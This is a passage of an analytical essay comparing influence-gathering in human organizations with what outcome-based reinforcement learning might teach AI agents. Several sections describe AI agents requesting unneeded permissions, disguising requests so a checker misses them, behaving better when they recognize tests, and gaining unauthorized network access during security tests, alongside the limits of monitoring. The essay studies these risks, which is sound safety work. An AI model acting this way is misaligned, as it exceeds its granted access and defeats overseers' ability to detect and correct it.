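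Market dominance isn't always necessary for political influence, or enough to secure it. In 2018 Congress relaxed its rules for small and medium-sized banks after intensive lobbying by regional banks, which had a lot to gain from a lasting exemption. They included Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, both of which failed in 2023. Banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion now faced less frequent tests of whether they could survive a crisis. The largest banks got little of what they wanted, and their smaller competitors were now less regulated. McCarty and Shahshahani cite the episode as a warning against watching only the biggest companies.

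Political favors can also backfire on the politicians who grant them. *Mergers, Lobbying, and Elections* (Broso and Valletti, 2026) models two companies that lobby a politician to block a reform that would increase competition. A merger increases lobbying, for the same reason as in Cowgill and colleagues' model. But it also helps voters tell from distorted policies which politicians are open to such influence, and so choose better ones.

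## Foresight, learning and selection: how people come to behave this way

A drug company that buys a competing project and abandons it has probably worked out beforehand what the competition would cost. It is harder to tell why a salesperson slows down after meeting a monthly goal. They may be trying to keep next year's goal from rising, or they may have fallen into the habit after several record months brought only harder goals.

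The difference matters because outcome-based reinforcement learning works whether or not the AI system expects a score, so it resembles the salesperson's habit more than the drug company's plan. If people gather influence only when they can see how it will help them, we may learn something from their behavior about AI systems that plan, but little about what AI systems would learn from scoring alone.

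Foresight, learning and selection should have different visible effects when an organization changes its rules. People with foresight can respond as soon as they hear about the change. People who learn from reward respond gradually, after receiving some payoffs. Selection can change the organization's overall behavior without any individual responding, as some people leave and others rise.

### A bureau that repeats whatever paid

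Niskanen's official knows what the bureau's services cost and what the legislature would pay for them. In *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics*, Bendor and Moe (1985) used a computer to simulate a bureau that knows only how efficient it has been and whether it is better off than before. The bureau repeats whatever it did before a gain.

Their example is an agency that enforces consumer protection rules on businesses. Each period goes as follows.

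1. A legislature of 101 members votes on the agency's budget. Each member takes a position between a 10 percent cut and a 10 percent increase, and the median position wins.
2. The bureau chooses its efficiency, which is the fraction of the budget it spends on enforcement. The rest is slack.
3. Consumers benefit from enforcement and businesses bear its costs. The more each group has at stake, the more it spends on helping friendly legislators and opposing the others.
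4. Each legislator finds out whether the last change of position improved the chance of re-election.

The bureau and the legislators adjust by trial and error. If the bureau gains after raising its efficiency, it raises efficiency again, and if it loses, it lowers efficiency. Legislators adjust their budget votes the same way, taking larger steps after larger gains. None of them forms a theory of how the system works or tries to predict the future.

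If *E* is the amount of enforcement, consumers put 50 + *E* − 0.002*E*² into politics and businesses put in 10 + 0.0046*E*². The two amounts are equal when *E* is about 184. Below that level consumers outspend businesses, so legislators do better by voting for larger budgets, and above it they do better by voting for cuts. The simulation starts with a budget of 100 and enforcement of 80, where budgets tend to rise.

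Suppose the bureau wants only a larger budget. It has no experience, so its first move is random. If it becomes more efficient, its budget grows, so it becomes more efficient again. Enforcement climbs until businesses outspend consumers and the legislature starts cutting the bureau's budget. After some swings in both directions, the system settles at enforcement of 184, a budget of 249 and an efficiency of 0.74, slightly below the bureau's initial 0.80, presumably because it learned from the budget cuts to become less efficient.

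If the bureau happens to become less efficient first, its budget still grows, because enforcement is still below 184. The bureau therefore keeps cutting its efficiency, and enforcement falls toward zero while the budget keeps rising. Legislators have no good way to stop this, because they can get more enforcement only by giving the bureau more money, and every increase rewards it for its latest cut in efficiency.

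Bendor and Moe call this superstitious learning. The budget was going to grow whatever the bureau did, but the bureau attributed the growth to its own last move. The bureau that became more efficient was as mistaken as the one that became more wasteful. It also did worse by its own standard, since its budget stopped growing at 249.

A bureau that wants slack as well as a larger budget drifts toward zero output, even if it tries efficiency first, because it gains directly from every dollar it doesn't spend on enforcement. Niskanen's later theory predicts that a well-informed official who values slack will have a smaller budget than one who values only size. But in the simulation, a slack-seeking bureau's budget grows without limit.

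### Slower learning, oversight and taxes

A bureau that learns more slowly can avoid the collapse. To simplify, suppose the legislature raises the budget by 5 percent a period as long as enforcement is below 184. A bureau that cuts its efficiency by 10 percent a period will produce about 5.5 percent less enforcement each period. After ten periods, its budget is 163 and its enforcement is 45, and nothing has happened to discourage it.

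A bureau that reduces its efficiency by only 2 percent a period produces about 2.9 percent more enforcement each period, because its budget grows faster than its waste. In the thirtieth period, enforcement passes 184 and the legislature begins to cut its budget, which is the bureau's first sign that becoming less efficient might be a mistake.

Bendor and Moe also tried a crude form of oversight. Legislators investigate only if they gave the bureau more money and got less enforcement, and the bureau dislikes the hearings and bad publicity that follow. This prevents the collapse, but half the budget still goes to slack because legislators don't react to falling efficiency as long as enforcement is rising.

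In another set of runs, consumers take account of the taxes they pay to support the bureau. Their enthusiasm then fades as the bureau becomes more wasteful, so the budget eventually stops growing.

| What the bureau wants | First move | Other conditions | Result without taxes: enforcement, budget, efficiency | Result with taxes: enforcement, budget, efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | More efficient | None | 184, 249, 0.74 | 178, 210, 0.85 |
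| Budget | Less efficient | None | Output near zero, budget keeps growing | 56, 1,485, 0.04 |
| Budget and slack | More efficient | None | Output near zero, budget keeps growing | 87, 1,509, 0.06 |
| Budget | Less efficient | Slow learning | 184, 360, 0.51 | 171, 321, 0.53 |
| Budget and slack | More efficient | Oversight | 184, 371, 0.50 | 170, 382, 0.45 |

Bureaus can therefore learn opposite habits from the same reward. Two bureaus that want the same thing and adjust at the same speed can end up with budgets of 210 and 1,485 because of one random move at the start. A bureau's habits also reveal little about its goals. With taxes included, the bureau that wants only a larger budget wastes 96 percent of its budget, a slightly larger share than the bureau that wants slack.

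Bendor and Moe also simulated bureaus that cared only about reaching a particular level of enforcement, which is the closest their model comes to a reward for output. With taxes included, a bureau that wanted 300 units of enforcement got 174, with a budget of 197 and an efficiency of 0.88. A bureau that wanted only 100 units got 101, but its budget rose to 1,473, more than seven times the other bureau's, even though it didn't want the money. Consumers wanted more enforcement than the bureau did, so legislators kept giving it money, and it wasted the money to keep enforcement down.

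These results complicate the argument that training will strengthen whatever influence-gathering an AI agent tries. In the simulation, waste brought the bureau a far larger budget than efficiency did, and an official with foresight would have chosen waste. The bureau that tried efficiency first never found this out, because efficiency was also rewarded. A learner can miss a well-rewarded way to gain influence if it gets an adequate reward for something else. It can also develop a habit of gathering resources even if they never helped it do anything.

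Real learners are probably less superstitious than the bureau in Bendor and Moe's model, which always repeats a successful move. Bendor and Moe note that a more realistic bureau would merely become more likely to repeat it. Such a bureau would sometimes try the alternative and might notice that its budget grew anyway. They also thought real bureaus seldom combined a desire for slack with a complete lack of oversight. They did not fit the model to any agency's records, so it shows what learning from reward could produce but not how officials actually came to behave as they do.

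### Learning to hold back in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can give people the same incentive many times and watch their behavior change. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) did this with the ratchet effect in *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*. Their subjects were Chinese students and Chinese managers, and the managers had dealt with planners' targets at work.

In this kind of game, a productive firm can avoid a demanding target by producing only as much as an unproductive firm would. Economists call it a pooling equilibrium when both types produce the same amount and neither would gain by changing.

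Players who had worked this out in advance would have held back from the first round. Instead, play moved gradually toward pooling and never fully reached it. The learning curve had a similar shape for students and managers, and for larger and smaller payments. This is what one would expect if people were learning from experience.

Players didn't learn to behave strategically only by playing the game, however. When the researchers multiplied the payments by five, players behaved more strategically at the start, before they had learned anything from playing. Some of them must have thought harder about what the planner would do. Managers also behaved more strategically when the instructions described planners and managers instead of an abstract game, while the wording made little difference to students. The managers had probably recognized a situation from work and applied what they already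 knew about it.

Even the gradual part of the change could have come from understanding. A player who receives a few harsh targets may suddenly realize why and hold back from then on. If many players realize this at different times, their average behavior would change smoothly, as it would if each player were slowly forming a habit.

The experiment also made the connection between output and target easier to learn than it would be in a factory. In the laboratory, the planner responds soon after the firm's choice, and the players then face the same problem again. A factory manager waits months for the next target, and by then the price of materials, the planner and the manager's staff may have changed. Because holding back output brings no staff or authority in the experiment, it is good evidence that people can learn strategic restraint but only indirect evidence that they would learn to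 gather influence.

### Promoting the people with the best results

Selection can fill an organization's upper ranks with people who gather influence even if nobody learns or plans anything. Suppose that 20 percent of junior managers hoard talent, and hoarding makes a manager one and a half times as likely to win each promotion. After one round of promotions, 27 percent of the managers at the next level will be hoarders. After three rounds the figure will be 46 percent, although nobody's behavior has changed. This assumes that hoarding helps equally at every level.

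The best evidence on promotion by results comes from sales. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) followed 38,843 sales workers at 131 US companies from 2005 to 2011, 1,553 of whom became managers. The Peter principle, from a satirical 1969 book, is that employees keep rising until they reach a job they can't do. Benson and colleagues tested the milder claim that companies promote people who excel in their current jobs over those who would make the best managers.

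Companies favored good sellers for promotion. A worker who sold twice as much as an otherwise similar colleague was 32 percent more likely to become a manager in a given month. A team's top seller was also more likely to be promoted, even after accounting for the amount sold.

Benson and colleagues judged the new managers by how workers' sales changed when the workers moved from one manager to another, which avoids crediting a manager for inheriting a strong team. They found that if one manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, each subordinate's sales were about 6 percent lower under the better seller.

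This simple comparison could mislead, because a company that promotes a mediocre seller may have seen some other talent in that person. Benson and colleagues therefore estimated the managerial quality of people promoted only because their company happened to be promoting many workers that month. Among these borderline cases, too, the best sellers made the worst managers. The researchers calculated that if companies had promoted people for managerial promise alone, their managers could have been 30 percent better, measured by their effect on subordinates' sales.

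The companies may have had good reasons not to do so. The prospect of promotion gives everyone on a team a reason to sell more. Sales figures are also harder to dispute than a boss's opinion of a worker's potential, so promoting on sales may reduce favoritism and the influence activities that Milgrom described. Workers who had shared more sales with colleagues tended to become better managers, but if companies had started rewarding shared sales, workers could have added one another's names to sales they made alone. Companies relied less on sales when the new manager would lead a large team, where a bad choice does more harm, and when strong commissions already gave workers a reason to sell.

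This is clear evidence that organizations give people authority because of their results. But the data don't show whether the people who rose had sought authority or would use it to get more. Individual sales work also leaves fairly little room to gather influence. A manager may raise the team's results by keeping the best engineers, but if a seller takes a colleague's customers, the colleague will probably object.

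For *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American companies. Some described colleagues who "milked" a plant by cutting maintenance and investment. This improved the plant's figures for a year or two, and the colleagues moved to better jobs before the equipment failed, leaving their successors to take the blame. Promoting people for short-term results would select such managers over more careful ones, even if the milking began as an honest attempt to save money.

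Jackall also reported that, above a certain level, managers took one another's competence for granted and thought that advancement depended on loyalty, appearance and the right patron, which is selection by an evaluator's opinion. His interviews show in detail how managers understood their own careers, but not how many plants they milked or whether those who did so rose faster than those who didn't.

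In a series of essays from 2019 and 2020, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz built a broader theory on Jackall's book. He argued that companies with many layers of management have trouble judging middle managers by results, so those managers compete over how they appear to their superiors. The competition is so intense that anyone who reserves some effort for family, honesty or the work itself tends to lose. Some of the winners had always cared mostly about getting ahead, and others made themselves into people who did.

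Mowshowitz's theory therefore combines selection with deliberate self-change and habit. The essays rely mainly on Jackall's interviews and on argument, so they propose a mechanism but add little evidence. Even if the theory is right, it describes organizations where rewards no longer depend on results. An AI agent whose score depends on passing a test is in nearly the opposite situation.

*Successful Resource Seeking Strategies* (2018), by McCaskill, Kiel and colleagues, simulates bureaucrats who follow simple rules for pursuing money and compete for a limited supply. The types of bureaucrat come from a 1967 book by the economist Anthony Downs, and range from climbers, who want power and prestige, to statesmen, who want what is best for society. No simulated bureaucrat changes its rule, so the mix of types can change only through selection, as more successful types replace less successful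 ones.

McCaskill and colleagues report that their results closely match the surveys of state agency heads by Bowling, Cho and Wright. But McCaskill and colleagues used those surveys to set the starting mix of officials, so the match is weak evidence that selection produced the attitudes in the surveys.

### People who pay to stay in charge

Learning can strengthen a behavior only after somebody has tried it, and people may initially try to hold on to authority because they like having it. Economists have measured this preference by offering people more money to give up authority.

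In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening had pairs of people, a principal and an agent, choose one of 36 cards. One card was best for the principal and another for the agent. A third, which lay face up, paid both a little, and the rest paid nothing. Each player could put effort into finding out what the cards were worth. More effort cost more money but gave a better chance of success.

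The principal began with the right to choose the card but could give that right to the agent. An agent who will get to choose has more reason to search, and an informed agent's choice might suit the principal almost as well as the principal's own. In one version of the game, the principal earned 40 points from their own best card and 35 from the agent's. If both were informed, the principal could therefore lose at most 5 points by giving up the choice. Giving it up also made it more likely that at least one of them would find a good card.

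In the two versions where delegating should have earned principals more, a principal who cared only about money would always have delegated. The actual delegation rates were 35.5 and 42.7 percent. Principals earned 30 percent more on average when they delegated in one version and 45 percent more in the other.

Underestimating their agents does not fully explain why principals kept control. The researchers asked these principals how much effort they expected from the agent in each case, then calculated what delegating would have earned them if their forecasts were right. They would have done better by delegating in 68 percent of the cases in one version and 92 percent in the other, assuming they then chose their own effort sensibly.

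Inexperience explains only part of principals' reluctance to delegate. When Fehr and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegation, principals delegated more often over time, but the increase stopped about halfway through. In the last 25 rounds, they delegated 56.5 percent of the time.

Principals seem to have disliked seeing the best card and then having the agent choose a different one. After this happened, they were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had earned the same amount without knowing what they had missed. In another version, where the agent could never overrule an informed principal, principals delegated 67.1 percent of the time, compared with 41.3 percent in a similar version where the agent could. Fehr and colleagues suggest that principals kept control to avoid regret.

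This looks partly like learning from reward, if reward includes feelings as well as money. The payments rewarded principals for delegating, but the annoyance of being overruled discouraged them from doing it. A researcher who recorded only the payments would have concluded that the principals were slow to learn.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, then developed a way to separate the value people put on a decision right itself from the value of what it helps them get. A large majority of their subjects put some value on the right itself. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the card game, but a different group, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), reached a similar result in France and Japan. Their paper, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, also tested whether people wanted control because they liked power, wanted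 to be independent of others or preferred to rely on themselves, and found a significant effect only for self-reliance.

These experiments are evidence against the claim that people accumulate influence because they are rewarded for results. In the card game, the reward for results favored giving authority away, but most principals kept it. Managers who refuse to delegate, or officials who resist a merger, may have the same preference for keeping authority, and might behave the same way on a flat salary. An AI agent need not share this preference, although it could have learned something similar from human writing.

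Keeping authority is different from seeking more of it, though. The principals in the card game started with their authority and could not use it to gain authority over anyone else. If Ferreira and colleagues are right that the motive is self-reliance, it would better explain why an executive refuses to delegate decisions than why one wants to take over another department.

### How much of the human record shows learning

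Some of the strongest evidence about rewards and influence suggests that people act with foresight. The Chinese graduates directed effort toward their evaluator before the program had rewarded them for courting anyone. They must have expected this to help, or brought the habit with them from school or an earlier job.

The tree planters who slowed down were also responding to an announcement of how their employer would set their pay, not to a pay cut they had already taken. Drug companies that kept their acquisitions just below the reporting threshold presumably did so because they knew the rule.

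Other cases could involve learning, but they don't separate it from other explanations. Experience must have helped the managers of job-training centers understand their performance measures, but they could also have read the rules carefully or talked to another center. Kerr's insurance staff, who paid out when in doubt, may have noticed which decisions brought complaints, or a colleague may have told them. People can acquire a habit by instruction or imitation without ever receiving the reward that made it worthwhile for someone else.

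The British chief executives in Guest's study behaved more like Bendor and Moe's bureau, in that they tended to make further acquisitions when earlier ones had enriched them. But a chief executive who is good at profiting from acquisitions, or whose board is easy to persuade, would also tend to do well the first time and try again. To separate these explanations, researchers would need acquisitions that enriched some executives and not others purely by luck.

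The laboratory games are therefore the best evidence of learning, but they concern hiding one's productivity and keeping authority one already has. There is hardly any direct evidence that people learn, from reward alone, to gather influence they didn't have before, though it may still happen. A cleaner test would reward people for gaining influence without letting them see the connection, and then check whether they went on to gain more. Organizations seldom provide such a test because they usually announce their incentives, hoping that people will respond to them.

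## Comparing organizations with reinforcement learning, condition by condition

Before AI agents were in common use, economists and AI researchers were already arguing about whether theories of human agents apply to AI. The best-known exchange took place in 2019, when language models could write passable paragraphs but could not yet do a job on a computer.

### The 2019 exchange and what followed

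*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways that AI could go badly wrong without a sudden takeover. AI might become extremely good at whatever people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, while the measures drift away from what people wanted. Training might also produce systems that try to expand their own influence.

In Christiano's account, training tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence would score well, because performing well is a sensible way to get it, much as an ambitious employee might work hard for a promotion. No one can tell from the score whether a system wants influence or simply wants to do the task.

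Christiano didn't know how often training would come across influence-seeking systems. One reason to worry was that influence is useful for a wide variety of goals, while the developers' intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system might be roughly pursuing the intended goal before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if its idea of the goal were still slightly wrong by then, making it a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as correcting the idea.

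The repair manager benefited from influence immediately. Christiano's system does good work during training and expects to gain influence later, so influence doesn't have to raise its training score.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that this fear didn't fit what economists know about agency. The dispute was about agency rents, which are what an agent gains beyond its next best alternative because the principal cannot observe or replace the agent perfectly. For example, a manager who gets $100,000 in pay and perks, and could get $90,000 for the same effort elsewhere, has a rent of $10,000.

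In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) thought it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If a principal loses $100,000 by delegating work worth $1 million, they should lose about $200,000 on work worth $2 million and still come out well ahead. Christiano's scenario seemed to need losses to grow so fast that more capable agents leave people worse off.

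Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when outcomes are noisy, and when agents are unique or can coordinate. According to Hanson, they have not found that it gets harder when agents are smarter. Most of their models already assume agents who reason perfectly, and the rents those agents gain are typically modest. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ones. He thought anyone who believed AI was radically different had the burden of arguing for it.

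Christiano replied that these models also assume a perfectly rational principal, so they don't cover one who can't follow what the agent is doing. And the child might well lose out if a neighboring king hired cleverer advisers, because the child would have to hand more decisions to his or her own advisers to keep up. Hanson answered that a few models do pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that the rents in them aren't huge. Other critics pointed out that advisers have in fact betrayed rulers. Standard agency models leave out betrayal because they assume somebody will enforce the contract. Historians could partly test the point by comparing how often advisers deposed child and adult rulers.

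In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the literature and consulted economists to see who was right. They concluded that agency theory was consistent with Christiano's scenario but was little help in judging how likely it was. Christiano had told them that the scenario didn't require unusually large rents. AI systems could collect ordinary ones for years and do the damage later with what they had accumulated. A bodyguard could similarly save up an ordinary salary, buy a gun and shoot the employer. Agency theory is used to estimate how much an agent can extract from the principal, not what the agent later does with it.

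Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found that results in this field depend heavily on each model's assumptions. The models usually assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, so they can't be used to estimate how likely the agent is to do something harmful that the principal didn't foresee. Carlier and Davidson still thought that new models might help to estimate the rents AI systems could earn. Complex tasks and poor monitoring would raise these rents, and competition between easily copied systems would lower them.

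Their conclusion applies to theoretical models. Field evidence on how people and organizations behave in a comfortable position is mixed, as the studies of protected executives and killer acquisitions show.

AI agents have since become ordinary products, and more economists and lawyers have taken up the comparison. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, liken a reward to a contract. Neither can cover every contingency, so a developer may know that a system is optimizing something without knowing what. Hadfield and Koh advise against simply relabeling the people in economic models as AI agents, partly because evidence about AI behavior is limited and quickly goes out of date.

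The legal scholar Noam Kolt thinks that the problems of delegation carry over to AI better than the remedies do. A bonus works on people because they want money. Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that an AI agent would need some kind of self-interest before a bonus could work on it, and that giving it one might create the conflict of interest the bonus was supposed to solve. Kolt adds that harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence. For example, a customer service agent that misstates a company's policy isn't pursuing a goal of its own.

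Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more confident about the remedies. They consider systems in which one AI model hands out subtasks to others and combines their answers. The supervising model can't observe everything, because each of the others works from different material and does calculations that nobody can fully interpret. They sort scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal that its principal doesn't share, into Arrow's two types: hidden action, when a system misbehaves unseen while doing a job, and hidden information, when it appears trustworthy until it has more freedom. They want researchers to try economists' solutions, such as reputation systems, screening and tournaments.

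Rauba and colleagues also argue that economic models may suit AI agents better than people, since developers explicitly train them to optimize an objective. This is the weakest part of their case, because training can adjust an agent toward an objective without making it want anything an incentive scheme could offer. They concede that it isn't clear what a contract with an AI system would be.

### One habit in training

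A small example shows what a score does without assuming that the agent wants it. Suppose an AI agent repairs software, and each attempt scores 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. In 20 percent of episodes the agent asks for permissions that the job doesn't strictly require, such as the right to edit other projects' files, and it always gets them. It succeeds in 70 percent of the episodes with extra permissions and in 50 percent of those without. Its average reward is

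0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54

Many training algorithms compare each attempt with an average like this one. Episodes in which the agent asks for permissions score 0.16 above the average, and the others score 0.04 below it, so training makes the agent more likely to ask. This happens even if the agent doesn't understand why the permissions help and the developer didn't want it to have them.

In a simple version of training, each update adds 0.2*p*(1 − *p*) to the log-odds of asking, where *p* is the current chance of asking and 0.2 is the gap between the two success rates. The first update raises *p* from 20 percent to about 20.5 percent. It passes 50 percent after 33 updates and 90 percent after about 100. If the agent had started by asking in one episode in a thousand, it would have needed about 5,000 updates to reach 50 percent, because training can strengthen only behavior the agent tries.

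The result depends on when the permissions help and on whether anyone objects to them.

| Situation | Success after asking | Success without asking | Average | Signal for asking | Signal for not asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions help within the episode | 70% | 50% | 0.54 | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| They help only after the episode ends | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| They help only afterwards, and asking wastes time | 45% | 50% | 0.49 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
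| They help at once, but a checker catches 40% of requests and scores those episodes 0 | 42% | 50% | 0.484 | −0.064 | +0.016 |

When the permissions help only after the episode ends, training neither encourages nor discourages asking for them, so an agent that already had the habit of asking could keep it. If asking reduces reward even slightly, training will gradually remove the habit.

Letting the agent keep its permissions from one episode to the next wouldn't necessarily change this. Suppose the algorithm credits each score only to steps in the same episode, and the agent obtains a permission in Monday's episode and uses it in Tuesday's. The benefit will then reinforce whatever the agent does on Tuesday, much as the simulated bureau credited its latest move for a budget that was growing anyway. The request for the permission gets credit only if the episode lasts long enough to include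 the benefit.

If a checker catches more than two-sevenths of the requests (about 29 percent), the agent does worse by asking than by not asking. But if the agent sometimes disguises its requests and the checker never catches the disguised ones, those episodes still succeed 70 percent of the time, so training will replace open requests with disguised ones.

### Reward as reinforcement or as a goal

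In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that training a system with reward does not necessarily make it want reward. In the kind of training used for language models, reward is a signal that adjusts the system's parameters. In one of Turner's examples, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the calculations that led the AI to do so, which were presumably about trash. If the AI later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because no press has ever strengthened a plan to do that.

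The agent in Ross's model plans around the fee schedule. If Turner is right, the AI agent in the permissions example has instead learned a tendency to ask for permissions in situations like those where asking came before success. It would then be better to compare it with people who learn from reward alone, but there is little evidence about them.

This isn't entirely reassuring, because a habit can continue after the scoring stops, whereas Ross's agent would stop seeking permissions the day the bonus ended.

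One reply is that training can strengthen thoughts about the score as easily as thoughts about trash. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a system which understands how people evaluate it will sometimes score higher than one that only tries to do what they want, because evaluators make mistakes. Training would then favor the system that aims for a good evaluation. The effect should be greatest when developers train one system on thousands of different tasks, because the tasks may have little in common except that each has a score. This is compatible with Turner's argument, which concerns what happens by default and doesn't cover systems that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

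Christiano's scenario can occur without a habit or a desire for reward. A system could want something else and score well so that developers will keep it and give it more to do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility at length in 2023. Such a system might never ask for extra permissions during training, and developers could not tell from its score what it wanted.

These accounts predict different behavior after training. Suppose the repair agent is deployed where nobody scores it and extra permissions don't help with the job. If it has learned a habit, it will probably keep asking for them. An agent that wants a high score has no reason to ask unless it thinks somebody is still scoring it. An agent that wants influence will ask whenever it expects to get away with it. Experimenters can create these conditions for an AI agent far more easily than economists can for a manager.

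### The conditions compared

The human record would be a good guide to AI agents if they resembled people in the ways that lead people to gather influence. Some differences weaken the inference from people to AI agents, and others suggest that AI agents could gather more influence than people have.

| Condition | People in organizations | AI agents in outcome-based training | Effect on the inference |
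|---|---|---|---|
| What the reward is for | Often size or an evaluator's opinion, even where output is the stated aim | Usually the result, sometimes a rating | Weakens it |
| Whether gains last | Often for years | Until the reset, unless episodes are long | Weakens it |
| Prior motives | A liking for control and a dislike of effort | Neither is built in | Mostly weakens it |
| Habits from human writing | Minor compared with experience | Present before reinforcement learning begins | Strengthens the conclusion, but by another route |
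| Number of trials | Dozens in a career | Thousands or more | Strengthens it where influence raises the score |
| Inspection, reset and replacement | Limited and expensive | Extensive but imperfect | Weakens it |
| Outside options | Can leave, or threaten to | None by default | Weakens it slightly |
| Legal and social checks | Law, reputation and shame | Little direct effect on the AI agent | Strengthens it |

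### What the reward pays for and how long gains last

A successful manager often gets a larger department, whereas an AI agent that passes a set of software tests gets only a higher score. Much of the human evidence is therefore of limited use for understanding reinforcement learning. Large shareholdings come closer to a reward for output, and the evidence on them suggests that they don't encourage managers to build empires.

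Some AI training does resemble the other kinds of reward. A human rating gives an AI agent a reason to please the rater, just as the Chinese graduates had a reason to please their evaluators. Kolt, like Hadfield and Koh, mentions a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI agent starts with $100,000 and has to make $1 million on a retail platform. In this task, money is both the result and the means of getting more. An agent trained on many such tasks would learn to accumulate money because that is the task, and we could predict this without the history of government bureaus.

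Developers may also give a high-scoring model more responsibility, as firms do with their best salespeople, by releasing it to more customers and connecting it to more systems. But this happens after training, so it can't strengthen any particular step in an episode. It could still matter if the system foresees it, or if developers repeatedly build new models from those that did best in use.

The reset removes much of the value of influence. A chief executive can spend ten years filling a board with friends, but an agent that loses everything at the end of a one-hour episode can profit only from influence that works within the hour. Extra permissions might do that, but a reputation or a loyal ally probably wouldn't. Carlier and Davidson made a similar point about deployed AI systems, which can't carry rents forward if somebody switches them off after each task.

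This difference is shrinking as AI agents take on longer jobs. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that choose what to remember and leave messages for their future selves. A training episode that covers a simulated year of running a business would give an agent time to benefit from influence it gained earlier, which would make the evidence from human organizations more relevant.

### What the learner starts with

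People in the card game liked having control. Nobody deliberately gives an AI agent that liking, so human behavior that comes from it is poor evidence of how an agent trained to maximize a score will behave.

An AI agent also has no inborn dislike of work. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people have one, whereas developers can in principle design rewards that prevent shirking. Officials and salespeople often use slack, padded budgets and low targets to avoid effort, and we have little reason to expect the same from a machine that doesn't tire.

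But dislike of effort also holds people back from seeking influence, as it may have done with executives protected by takeover laws. Effort takes an AI agent only time and computing power, so the agent may keep asking for permissions after a person would have stopped. AI agents' lack of human motives weakens the inference from organizations to AI overall, but by less than it would if all those motives pushed people toward influence.

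AI agents do acquire some tendencies from people, because developers train language models to predict enormous amounts of human writing before any reinforcement learning. Hadfield and Koh note that this text includes economics textbooks and accounts of human economic behavior, and that the models can show biases similar to people's. A model trained on thousands of stories about office politics might ask for a bigger budget when playing a department head, simply because department heads in the stories do.

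If a model starts with such habits, training could reinforce them sooner. In the permissions example, an agent that starts out asking in 20 percent of episodes reaches 50 percent about 150 times sooner than one that starts at 0.1 percent. But human writing also contains plenty of advice about staying within one's authority, and a model may pick that up instead. If AI agents end up gathering influence because they imitate people, the prediction will have come true for a different reason, since rewards for results will have spread the behavior but not originally caused it.

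### How many trials the learner gets

Suppose a manager seeks extra authority in four years out of twenty and has a good year 70 percent of the time with it and 50 percent without. There is about a one-in-four chance that the years with extra authority will look no better than the rest, so the manager could finish a whole career without learning that seeking extra authority helped.

Training can run 10,000 episodes with the same odds, which makes the gap between the success rates about 17 times its likely random error. Reinforcement learning can therefore pick up advantages that are too small or too irregular for any person to notice. This is probably the best reason to think that AI agents could learn from reward what people apparently don't. But training will also respond to small disadvantages, and so remove a habit that a manager would have kept.

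More trials don't help if the agent stops experimenting. Hadfield and Koh describe evidence that separate pricing algorithms can end up charging more than competition would allow. Some researchers think this happens because the algorithms explore too little and abandon strategies too early. An AI agent could settle on honest work in the same way, just as one of the simulated bureaus settled on efficiency.

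### Inspection, reset and replacement

A firm can't replay a manager's year with one decision changed, or read a record of everything the manager did. An AI developer can come close to doing both with a model, because it can run the same task a thousand times and store every step. It can also go back to an earlier version of the model if it doesn't like the results, and penalize a habit before it spreads. No owner or legislature has had this much power over an agent, which is a substantial reason to doubt that AI agents will accumulate influence the way people and organizations have.

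How much it helps depends on whether developers can find what they are looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were mistakenly connected to the internet. A first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

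Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years. Developers therefore have to rely on AI to inspect AI at this scale, and Kolt warns that monitoring agents are susceptible to the same risks as the agents they monitor.

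Even complete records of what a model did may leave its aims unclear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had missed. It also acknowledged that models might recognize tests more often than the company believed. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test would be like the English emergency departments that brought in extra staff for the weeks when the government was measuring them.

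In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts but removed nothing.

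Inspection seems to work better on habits than on hidden aims. A developer who suspects that an agent asks for too many permissions can count the requests and penalize them. A system that behaves well because it expects more freedom later is much harder to detect, since its records would show only good behavior. The developer's advantages therefore weaken the inference considerably for learned habits but much less for Christiano's scenario.

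### Leaving and being punished

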